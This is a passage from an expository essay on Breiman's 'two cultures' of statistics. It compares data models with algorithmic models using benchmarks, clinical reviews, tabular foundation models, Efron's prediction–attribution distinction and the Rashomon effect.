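The Statlog Project, a 1994 comparison of 18 classification methods, did include data models such as linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which assume that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution. It also included neural networks and decision trees. Breiman ranked random forests against the Statlog results on the four datasets that had separate test sets (letters, satellite, shuttle and DNA). Random forests came first on all four. The next best method had an average rank of 7.3, so no older method can have been near the top on all four. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because Breiman developed random forests in the late 1990s, and the Statlog results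 were published in 1994.

The digits are small images of handwritten ZIP code numerals, which AT&T Bell Labs used to test many methods. A standard run of the forest had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network tailored to these data, a difference of about 22 digits in a test set of 2,007. A support vector machine had the lowest error rate of the three, 4.1%. This method finds the boundary between two classes that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, here after adding products of up to four pixel values as extra inputs.

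On a larger collection of digits, Yali Amit and Donald Geman reached an error rate of 0.7%, close to the limits of human error. They averaged more than 1,000 shallow trees grown on many thousands of small geometric features they had defined for the task. All these competing methods were algorithmic models, and the work of adapting them to handwriting probably mattered as much as the choice of algorithm.

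### Efron's warnings and the Ping-Pong theorem

Efron gave two rules for reading such results in his comment on Breiman's article. Rule 1 was "New methods always look better than old ones". He thought it was very difficult to run an honest comparison and easy to cheat without meaning to, by choosing favourable examples or by putting less effort into "the dull old standard" than into the exciting new one. Rule 2 was that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. Statisticians can easily check how efficient a logistic regression is, but working out the limitations of a support vector machine is hard.

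Breiman replied that he too had once thought neural networks were overhyped. He changed his mind at his first Neural Information Processing Systems conference, in 1992, where many speakers reported better test-set accuracy than he had ever seen. This does not really answer Rule 1, because researchers seldom give talks about problems on which their new method did worse.

Hoadley made a related point with what he jokingly called the Ping-Pong theorem. If Fair, Isaac gave Breiman its data and the performance of its best model, he could build a random forest that beat it. If Breiman then revealed the forest's performance, the company could build a set of scorecards that beat the forest, though it might need more characteristics and more segments (groups of borrowers with a scorecard each). Hoadley added that experience in this kind of contest was on his company's side. Whoever works on the data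 last, knowing the score to beat, has an advantage regardless of the type of model they use.

### Logistic regression in medicine

Medicine is a good place to look for fair comparisons because logistic regression is its standard method and many researchers have tried to improve on it. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes–no outcome for patients, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors per study.

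Most of the studies reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The reviewers extracted 282 comparisons and checked each for five signs of unfairness:

- a biased or unclear validation procedure
- selecting variables from the data for only one of the two methods
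- treating continuous variables differently
- giving the two methods different predictors
- correcting for rare outcomes in only one of them

A comparison with none of these counted as having a low risk of bias. In the 137 comparisons at high risk, machine learning had a clear advantage over logistic regression, equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 at low risk, the average difference was zero. For a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval around that average would put machine learning between about 0.71 and 0.78.

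This is what one would expect from Efron's first rule, although the regressions were not especially well made. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked whether a predictor's effect followed a curve instead of a straight line. But the result is limited in scope. Christodoulou and colleagues left out studies of images, signals and very large sets of variables, and they counted penalised regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero to reduce overfitting, as logistic regression. Most of the neural networks had a single hidden layer, so the review also reflects older machine learning.

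Later reviews of particular conditions mostly agree. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* gives pooled AUCs of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning, with no significant difference. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* gives 0.75 for machine learning and 0.76 for other models. For stroke patients, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports averages of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. The exception is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach surgery, which reports 0.85 for machine learning against 0.78, but the machine-learning advantage is based on only two studies.

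Pooled averages like these can mislead when the two kinds of model come from different studies. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reports typical clinical scores of 0.78–0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83–0.87 for boosted trees, but notes that the disease, sample size and validation method change along with the model. Comparisons on the same patients are much better evidence.

### Forecasting competitions and life outcomes

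Competitions with a hidden test set address part of Efron's complaint, because the advocates of each method do their own tuning. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of them, known as the M competitions. Entrants in M4, held in 2018, forecast 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. All six entries that used machine learning alone were less accurate than a benchmark that averaged three versions of exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent observations more weight. The winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark.

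M5, in 2020, had a different result. Its 42,840 series were all Walmart sales figures, and the winner used gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The winner beat the best statistical benchmark by about 22%, though fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark. A likely reason for the change is that the sales series resembled one another and came with prices and a calendar of events, so an algorithm could learn from thousands of products at once.

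Life outcomes have been harder to predict than sales. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on about 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, such as school grades and eviction. The data included nearly 13,000 variables covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation among held-out families in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression with four predictors chosen by a researcher did only slightly worse.

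### Pretrained models for tables

All the medical and social data above are tables, with a row for each person and a column for each variable. The main recent change in predicting from tables is the tabular foundation model, and TabPFN was the first to be widely used. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) describes such a model as a large neural network pretrained on millions of simulated tables. An analyst gives it the training cases and a new case together, and it returns a prediction without fitting any parameters to those data.

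Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods in *TabArena*, using 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. The ranking depended heavily on tuning effort. When they kept the best of some 200 settings for each method, CatBoost, a version of boosted trees, came first. When they instead combined many tuned versions of the same method, a neural network came first, and none of the top three methods would have beaten CatBoost without this step. TabPFN's second version won by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it, those with at most 10,000 training cases.

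Erickson and colleagues scored the methods on an Elo scale, borrowed from chess. Their baseline, set at 1,000 points, was a random forest with default settings, the type of model Breiman had graded A+ for prediction. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten comparisons for every one lost. By November 2026 the leading entry on their public leaderboard had about 2,000 points, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a developer's report on its own models.

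*Beyond IID* (2026) uses a harder benchmark of 142 datasets, including some where the test cases come from a later period or from a hospital or country absent from the training data. At least one pretrained model matched or beat every other method on 70% of the datasets, but tuned trees and neural networks did better on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on those with test cases from new groups, such as an unseen hospital. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), its developers' report on a newer version, describes a much smaller gap, although tuned neural networks still lead on large tables.

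*TabAbax* (2026) lists results for 41 methods on its 44 datasets with numerical outcomes. Linear regression won 17% of its head-to-head comparisons, even after tuning and ensembling, while the leading pretrained model won 87%. Newer methods also do well in credit scoring, Hoadley's field. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), boosted trees are the strongest conventional method, but the pretrained TabPFN-3 beats CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

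On biomedical tables, however, the old methods hold up better. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, ranked 21 methods on each of 94 datasets. These are some of the average ranks, where 1 would be best:

| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained model | 8.0 |
| TabM | Neural network | 8.2 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 9.1 |
| Elastic net | Penalised linear model | 10.9 |
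| Random forest | Averaged trees | 11.6 |
| Plain linear model | Linear model, untuned | 15.2 |
| Decision tree | Single tree | 18.8 |

The single tree came last, so Breiman's ten-dataset comparison had tested the forest against a weak method. The penalised linear model and the forest were about level. Replacing a plain linear model with a tuned, penalised one gained more than four places, which left it only three places from the top of the table. That fits Efron's comment that the new algorithms' success had to depend on some form of biased estimation, because a penalty is a simple way to accept some bias in return for less variance. The differences among the ten best methods were not statistically significant.

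These benchmarks use off-the-shelf equations rather than models chosen to suit the scientific question, so Cox might not have accepted them as a test of data modelling. They also mostly measure how well a model ranks cases, whereas a doctor may need the risk itself to be right, a property called calibration. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the outcome.

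In a preregistered analysis, Ebrahim tested calibration by simulating patients whose true risks were known. TabPFN-3.5 was about as well calibrated as a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios. It was better in the other four, all of which had 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, or about six cases to learn from. The margins for calling two models equal were so wide that even a perfect model, which predicted the true risks themselves, counted as no better than the regression in 12 scenarios. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the pretrained models did better than the regression in 25% to 38% and worse in none. Even carefully chosen scenarios can therefore fail to reveal a difference between methods.

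### Images, speech and language

Algorithmic models now clearly predict better than data models for images, speech and language. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which involved labeling photographs using 1,000 categories, a deep neural network's five best guesses omitted the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Speech recognition had long relied on hidden Markov models, which are data models in Breiman's sense because they describe how a hidden sequence of speech sounds generates the recorded signal. Neural networks replaced parts of these models from about 2010 and later replaced them entirely. Every leading system for translating text or answering questions is now a neural network.

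The kind of input explains part of this. A single pixel carries almost no information about what is in a photograph, so a good model has to build its own features from thousands of pixels. A column in a medical table, such as age or blood pressure, is already a meaningful quantity, and someone probably recorded it because it was known to matter. Much of the feature-building has therefore been done before the analysis begins.

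Noise is also part of the explanation. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works best where the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in handwriting recognition, and that the signal in clinical problems is often weak. People can read almost any handwritten digit correctly. Eviction is a much noisier problem, and nobody can tell from a nine-year-old's records who will face it six years later.

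Prediction error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, so which model predicts better can depend on the noise and the number of cases. In a hypothetical problem with a noise of 80, a linear rule has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 1, while a flexible rule has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 6. Their total errors are 86 and 87, so the linear rule predicts slightly better. Variance is roughly proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the number of cases. If the noise falls to 1, the totals become about 6.0 and 2.1, and the flexible rule predicts much better. If the noise stays at 80 but there are ten times as many cases, the totals are 85.1 and 81.6. The flexible rule's error is then only about 4% lower, which might not justify giving up a readable equation.

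Without pretraining, a flexible method needs many cases to reduce its variance, whereas TabPFN has already learned from simulated tables what relationships between variables tend to look like. This pretraining is probably why it does best on small tables, where flexible methods used to be weakest. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scores slightly higher than boosted trees on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease (0.842 against 0.828, and 0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

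TabPFN is an algorithmic model by Breiman's criterion because it does not describe how any particular table arose. But its developers had to decide what kinds of data-generating process to simulate. Some of its accuracy on small tables therefore comes from their assumptions about how data arise, which they put into the training tables instead of an equation.

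## Prediction, estimation and attribution as different goals

A benchmark ranks models by how well they predict, but a medical researcher may care more about which blood tests are related to survival. Some statisticians therefore explain the two cultures by their goals. On this account one group mainly wants predictions, the other mainly wants to understand what produced the data, and each has developed tools for its own job. Efron set out this view 19 years after his comment on Breiman's article. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, distinguishes three uses of regression:

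- **Prediction:** working out the outcome for a new case.
- **Estimation:** recovering the relationship behind noisy data, with a statement of uncertainty.
- **Attribution:** deciding which individual variables are related to the outcome, as significance tests try to do.

He illustrates all three goals with the records of 812 very sick newborns at an African hospital, of whom 207 died. A logistic regression used 11 measurements taken when each baby arrived. Estimation produced the coefficients and their standard errors, and attribution found six of the 11 coefficients significant at the 5% level. For prediction, the rule was to expect a death whenever the estimated probability was above 25%. This rule was wrong for 18% of the babies, or about 20% in cross-validation. A random forest reduced the cross-validated error to 17% but gave no coefficients or significance tests.

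Traditional regression assumes what Efron calls a surface plus noise. Each combination of inputs has a true average outcome, these averages form a surface, and random variation hides it. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks are built to predict accurately without describing the surface, so Efron calls them pure prediction algorithms. In his data on 164 male doctors who took a cholesterol-lowering drug, a traditional curve relating the share of the dose taken to the fall in cholesterol is smooth. The random forest's curve is jagged, so a tiny change in the dose can make the predicted benefit jump. Such jumps do no harm in a system that recommends films, but they are hard to believe as a description of how the body responds to a drug.

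### The mean and the median

Efron suspects that prediction is the easiest of the three tasks. His first example uses 25 independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1. An analyst could estimate μ by the average or the median of the observations.

The average has a variance of 1/25, or 0.04. For normal data, the median's variance is about π/2 times as large, or about 0.063. (That factor is the large-sample value, and the exact one for 25 observations is slightly lower.) Neither estimate is biased, so these variances are also the expected squared errors, and the median's is about 57% larger.

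Now suppose the task is to predict one new observation from the same distribution. The new observation varies around μ with a variance of 1, independently of the earlier data, so the two sources of error add up:

expected squared prediction error = 1 + variance of the estimate

The average now scores 1.04 and the median about 1.063, only 2% worse. Most of the error comes from the new observation itself, and no estimate can reduce that part.

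Efron adds in a footnote that the gap returns if the task is to predict the average of several new observations, because their individual variation cancels out. The median is 16% worse than the mean for an average of ten observations, 46% worse for 100, and 57% worse as the number grows without limit, where predicting the average becomes the same as estimation.

This matters for the comparisons of logistic regression with machine learning, because test error is calculated from predictions for individual cases. Two models can have almost the same error on held-out patients even if one estimates the underlying relationship much more accurately.

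### Many weak signals

The second example compares prediction with attribution. Efron imagines a microarray study that measures the activity of thousands of genes in each person. Half the people are sick. The genes include N₀ useless ones, whose average activity is the same in the sick and the healthy, and N₁ useful ones, whose averages differ between the groups by a fixed amount. All the measurements are independent. The question is how rare the useful genes can be before each task becomes impossible.

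A simple way to predict is to weight each gene by how much the two groups differed in the training data, and then add up a new person's weighted measurements. The useful genes all tend to push this total in the right direction, so their combined contribution grows in proportion to N₁. The useless genes also receive some weight by chance, but their contributions are as likely to be positive as negative. They mostly cancel, leaving a random error that grows only as √N₀. Accuracy therefore depends on

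N₁ / √N₀

and prediction remains possible as long as the number of useful genes keeps pace with the square root of the number of useless ones.

Attribution has to judge each gene separately. Let z be the difference between the two groups for one gene, measured in standard errors. The probability that this gene is useful is

1 / (1 + (N₀ / N₁) × f₀(z) / f₁(z))

where f₀(z) and f₁(z) describe how often useless and useful genes produce that value of z. If N₁ grows only as fast as √N₀, the ratio N₀/N₁ grows without limit and the probability falls towards zero for any given z. Attribution therefore needs N₁ to grow in proportion to N₀ itself.

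Suppose the study has 100 people, and a useful gene's average differs between the groups by 0.4 standard deviations. Classifying new people by one such gene would get 42% of them wrong, hardly better than a coin toss. Machine-learning researchers call such a predictor a weak learner. The table shows the results when the analyst combines all the genes, weighting each by its z.

| Useless genes | Useful genes | People misclassified | Probability that a gene with z = 3 is useful |
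|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | about 4% | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | about 2% | 21% |

In the larger study, prediction is slightly better, but most genes that look promising are false positives. The calculation depends on the genes being independent. The activity of real genes is often correlated, which makes the errors from the useless ones cancel less well. Efron claims only that prediction is much easier than attribution in this example, and he uses real data to support the claim.

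### Removing genes from the prostate study

The real study measured 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. Efron divided the men at random into a training set and a test set of 51 each. A random forest built on the training set misclassified one man in the test set. Over 100 random divisions, the most common result was two errors, and Efron puts the error rate at 3.7%. The rate was far higher when he divided the men by ID number. On the original division, boosted trees made two errors, a neural network seven or eight, and a support vector machine 11.

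The forest also gave each gene an importance score, which adds up how much the splits on that gene improved the separation of cancer patients from healthy men over all the trees. This score differs from the shuffling measure that Breiman applied to the hepatitis data. Only 348 genes scored above zero, because the trees never used the others. Gene 1031 scored highest, and about 25 more stood out from the rest.

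Efron then deleted the highest-scoring genes, grew a new forest on what was left, and counted its errors on the 51 test men.

| Genes removed | Errors among 51 men |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 80 | 2 |
| 160 | 2 |
| 348 | 0 |
| 712 | 1 |

After Efron deleted all 348 genes, the new forest made no errors. It used 364 other genes. Efron deleted those as well, for a total of 712, and a forest grown on the remaining 5,321 genes made one error. A large loss of accuracy would have shown up in a test on 51 men, but the test is too small to rule out a smaller loss, since even a forest with a true error rate of 5% would sometimes make no errors.

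An importance score measures how much one particular forest relied on a gene, which depends on what other genes were available. In the experiment, 364 genes with a score of zero were enough for near-perfect prediction, so a zero score did not show that a gene was uninformative. High-scoring genes were not necessarily needed either, since the forest did just as well without gene 1031 and all the other high scorers. A small positive score does not establish that a gene is related to cancer, because each split chooses the best of about 78 randomly drawn genes, and with so few men in the data, some genes will be chosen by luck.

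In the hepatitis data, either of variables 12 and 17 could replace the other. The prostate data present the same difficulty on a larger scale, because hundreds of genes can replace hundreds of others. Efron concludes that a great many genes are weakly correlated with the cancer and that different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly.

Methods designed for attribution gave a different kind of answer. Efron calculated z for each gene separately and used all 6,033 values to estimate the probability that a gene with a given z was useless. For 29 genes this probability was 20% or less. He also tried the lasso, a penalised regression that chooses the coefficients β to minimise

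average squared error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … )

A larger λ sets more of the coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso keeps only a few variables. For a yes–no outcome such as cancer, a measure of fit from logistic regression replaces the squared error. The lasso made 13 errors on the test set, where the forest had made one. Yet when Efron applied the lasso to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest had large values of z, and he considered it a useful guide to which genes were important. On these data, the forest predicted better than the lasso but was a worse guide to individual genes.

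### When a false model predicts better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, had already argued that researchers confuse explanation with prediction, though she defined these goals differently from Efron. She uses "explanation" to mean testing a causal theory with data, which is more demanding than Efron's attribution. She treats description, a compact summary of the data, as a separate goal.

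The goal affects most steps of an analysis, including the choice of variables. Researchers who want to explain the final price in an online auction may leave out the number of bidders, because that number depends on some of the same things as the price. Someone forecasting the price before the auction also leaves it out, but only because nobody knows it yet. Halfway through the auction, the forecaster can use the number of bidders so far. Even missing values can be useful for prediction. For example, a gap in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraud, whatever the reason for the gap.

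Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction, but only seven had properly built or tested a predictive model. In several other fields, Shmueli found authors who used "predictive power" to mean how well a model fitted the data used to build it.

Her mathematical argument starts from the division of expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, so that the model represents the theory accurately. A forecaster wants the smallest total, and may accept some bias in return for a larger reduction in variance. Suppose the true relationship is

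y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

A regression on both variables has no bias, but it has to estimate two coefficients. A regression on x₁ alone is false and therefore biased, but its variance is lower. Shmueli cites a general condition for when the smaller model predicts better. With one omitted variable, and with both variables measured from their averages, it reduces to

σ² > n × β₂² × s² × (1 − r²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of cases, s² is the variance of x₂, and r is the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The right side measures how much x₂ contributes that x₁ does not already supply. The false model therefore wins when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the two variables are highly correlated, or there are few cases.

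For example, let σ² be 25, let β₂ and s² both be 1, and let r be 0.9. With 100 cases, the right side is 19 and the false model predicts better. With 200 cases, it is 38 and the true model predicts better. If the variables were uncorrelated, the true model would need only 26 cases to predict better.

The result shows that the more accurate of two models isn't always closer to the truth. The false model predicts better only when the omitted variable would have improved the predictions very little, and with more data the true model eventually predicts better. But a researcher may want to know whether the omitted variable, x₂, has any effect, even if it adds little to prediction, and would get the wrong answer by relying on the model that predicts better.

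Shmueli thinks these different goals explain the rivalry between statistics and data mining better than differences in the size of datasets do. In her later slides, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?* (2019), she gives social science a "monopoly" on explanation, machine learning one on prediction and statistics one on description. In the 2010 article, she treats explanatory and predictive power as separate dimensions and asks researchers to report both, rather than concluding that a model must serve only one goal. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy has low explanatory power but high predictive power, since navigators went on using its predictions long after astronomers had rejected the theory.

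### Accurate predictions with unstable coefficients

A method that produces readable coefficients can predict well even when those coefficients are unreliable. Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess made this argument to economists in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017). They wrote that machine learning is built to predict outcomes (ŷ), whereas most economic research needs estimates of particular coefficients (β̂).

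They used survey data on American house values to demonstrate the problem. They divided the houses at random into ten groups and fitted a lasso to each. The ten equations predicted about equally well, but few variables appeared consistently across them. This happens because many variables overlap. Floor area and the number of rooms, for instance, carry much of the same information, so an equation can use either one and give similar predictions. An ordinary regression that included both would have large standard errors, from which the analyst could see that the data could not separate them. The lasso may keep one and drop the other, and the coefficient of the variable it keeps then absorbs part of the effect of the one it dropped.

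Statisticians have worked out when the lasso can be expected to find the right variables. Roughly, if one regresses each useless variable on all the useful ones, the absolute values of the coefficients in each regression must add up to less than 1. The condition fails when useless variables closely resemble the useful ones. Analysts can seldom check it, because they would need to know in advance which variables are useful.

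Mullainathan has since applied the same division to language models. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) distinguishes between using a model to forecast an outcome from text and using it to measure something for another analysis. For forecasting, the paper requires "no training leakage", meaning that the researcher's sample must not overlap with the model's training text. Otherwise, a model asked to forecast a company's profits from an old news report might have been trained on text that reported the result. For measurement, the paper requires a small validation sample to correct the later estimates. If a model rates thousands of speeches for optimism, for example, people could rate a few hundred of them. High agreement between the two sets of ratings would not be enough, because even rare mistakes can distort a comparison between parties if they are more common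 for one party's speeches.

### Breiman's reply

Breiman argued that algorithmic models were useful for more than prediction. When Efron objected that most statistical surveys aim to identify causal factors, Breiman replied that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it ranks as important. If a model barely improves on predicting that every patient will survive, he saw little reason to believe what it implied about causes.

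In his 2001 article, Breiman had used gene data to support this view. He trained a random forest on 81 lymphoma samples, with 4,682 genes and three classes, and plotted the importance of every gene. The forest had a low error rate, and its gene rankings agreed with those from other algorithmic methods. He added that statisticians at some major drug companies were using random forests for this purpose. But agreement among methods designed to find useful predictors does not show that the other genes are uninformative, and Breiman did not report removing the top genes and refitting the forest.

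The prostate experiment doesn't contradict his warning that poor accuracy is a good reason to distrust a model's account of the data, as variables 7 and 11 showed in the hepatitis example. But it seriously weakens the positive half of his claim. Two forests with no genes in common were almost equally accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one list of genes to the other. Both lists could be right if all 712 genes are related to cancer, but then "important" would mean very little, and the forests' scores could not be used to tell which of the 712 were there by chance.

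Breiman's definition has the same problem. He proposed that a variable is important if deleting it seriously reduces accuracy, but he recognised that this fails for two correlated variables, because when one is deleted the other still provides much of the same information. He thought deleting both might reveal their importance. In the prostate data, deleting 712 genes together did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so by this definition none of them is important.

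His claim is more plausible when there are few variables and they measure different things. In the data on newborn babies, the variables a decision tree split on agreed well with those that were significant in the logistic regression. Preliminary tests and discussions with doctors had already cut the inputs from 81 to 11, which probably removed much of the overlap between them.

### Whether the goals form a continuum

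In *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution" by Bradley Efron*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) agree with many of Efron's arguments but see "more of a continuum between the old and new methodology". They expect each to improve by borrowing from the other. All three have worked on both kinds of method. Friedman co-wrote the book on decision trees, and Tibshirani introduced the lasso.

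This is convincing as a description of methods, and the gene-removal result does not contradict it. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty, and a neural network with one unit can be a logistic regression. Efron's analysis of the 29 genes combined a traditional test for each gene with a newer technique that used data from all 6,033 genes at once. He too hopes that the two sides will reunite, although he thinks the work has barely begun.

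Prediction and estimation also lie on a continuum. In a footnote about the median, Efron describes how prediction gradually becomes estimation as the number of new observations increases, and in his 2001 comment he had called estimation and testing "a form of prediction". A drug trial on 20 patients, for instance, is meant to predict which drug would do better if doctors tested all possible patients.

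Attribution is harder to place on the same continuum as prediction and estimation. Testing the prostate cancer forests on thousands more men would measure their predictive accuracy more precisely. But if forests built on different genes continued to predict almost equally well, the larger test would not show which genes were involved in the disease.

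## Many equally accurate models, and whether accuracy requires complexity

Efron could delete hundreds of genes from the prostate data and still grow an accurate forest, because many different forests fit those data about equally well. Breiman had pointed out in 2001 that many models can have almost the same error rate but describe the relationship between inputs and outcome differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

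Later researchers gave the collection of good models a name and a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some class whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + ε

The set of good models depends on the analyst's choice of model class, margin and measure of error. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), for example, how much good models disagreed varied considerably with the measure used to define "good". For most model classes nobody can list the whole set, as *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, so researchers usually train a few dozen models and treat them as a sample.

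### Breiman's examples

Breiman's simplest example is a search for the best linear regression using five of 30 variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Analysts usually pick the equation with the smallest error, but many others generally have errors within 1% of the smallest. Breiman wrote out three equations of the kind an analyst might find. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

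Decision trees and neural networks behave the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. All 32 had about the same test error, but each gave a different picture of the data.

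Breiman thought the existence of many equally accurate models was most damaging to data models, because their main attraction is a simple account of how the inputs affect the outcome, and contradictory accounts can all pass the usual checks. He complained that medical journals had made logistic regression and the Cox model their standard methods without considering that another model might fit equally well and lead to a different conclusion.

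Breiman's remedy for weak goodness-of-fit tests was to rank models by accuracy, but that does not solve this problem. He noted that the five-variable equations are just as hard to tell apart by test error. How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to claim. An analyst who only needs predictions for similar cases can use any of the 32 networks. But a network is no better than a regression for finding out which inputs matter, as Breiman wanted to do with the hepatitis patients.

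His partial remedy was to average many competing models. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which averaged logistic regressions, each using four of 15 variables, were significantly more accurate and more stable than a single four-variable regression. A random forest does this with decision trees. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, accepts that averaging improves stability but thinks it leaves the basic problem unsolved, because the average of several contradictory causal accounts that fit the same data is seldom the right account.

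### Equal test scores and different behaviour

D'Amour led the largest study of the effect in working machine-learning systems, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The procedure then picks one of them arbitrarily, for example through its random starting weights. This choice does no harm until the models are used in conditions that the held-out data did not include.

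One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts can determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day, for example, fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infectious under the first pair of values and about 30% under the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so it could not give a reliable forecast even though it was exactly right. The usual solution is to add outside information, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious.

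They then trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The table shows the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of them, and a separate set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
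| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The fall in average accuracy is the familiar effect of distribution shift. The spread in accuracy is a separate problem. Some networks were much more accurate than others on pixelated images, and results on the ordinary test barely predicted which ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two of these networks gave different labels 16% of the time.

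Simple models had the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear equations to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different representatives from groups of variants that usually occur together. The equations were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people of other backgrounds. Accuracy in the first group was weakly related to accuracy in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

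Later research has looked more closely at whether better models reduce the problem. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 copies of each design that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test could distinguish only two networks from the best of their group. Yet the 50 copies did not all make the same prediction for 1.2% of blood-cell images with one design, and for 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

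Larger networks agreed with each other more often when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, a larger design raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans with a unanimous diagnosis rose by about ten percentage points. On X-rays, accuracy and unanimity both stayed about the same, although networks with the larger design agreed unanimously on a somewhat different set of images.

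This qualifies D'Amour's view, in his 2021 comment, that the Rashomon effect is more pronounced in more flexible models. In his earlier study, copies of a larger, more accurate network disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 16% for a smaller network. But the larger network's accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more from copy to copy. Higher accuracy seems to reduce disagreement on familiar cases without determining how a model will behave on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour recommends testing directly for the behaviour that matters, using more knowledge of the subject, and collecting better data.

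### The Occam dilemma

Breiman thought that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, conflicted with accuracy in prediction. He called this the Occam dilemma and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests an F, but ranked random forests higher for prediction.

Breiman knew that readable models were useful. In the late 1970s, he studied delays in criminal trials in Colorado and showed the state's judges a decision tree. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on the split, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those guys in District N were dragging their feet.

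Even so, Breiman advised analysts to choose the most accurate model first and try to understand it afterwards. He wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." A readable equation can show how inputs and outcomes are related, but he thought an analyst could also learn this by experimenting with a black box, as he did when he shuffled the hepatitis variables.

His second medical example used 345 patients with liver problems. A random forest can measure how similar two patients are by how often they land in the same leaf. With this measure, Breiman found that the patients with severe problems formed two groups, one with high results on three of the blood tests and one with low results. A standard logistic regression would not have revealed these groups because it gives each test a single coefficient. But the forest misclassified 28% of patients, and Breiman did not report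 checking for the two groups in other data.

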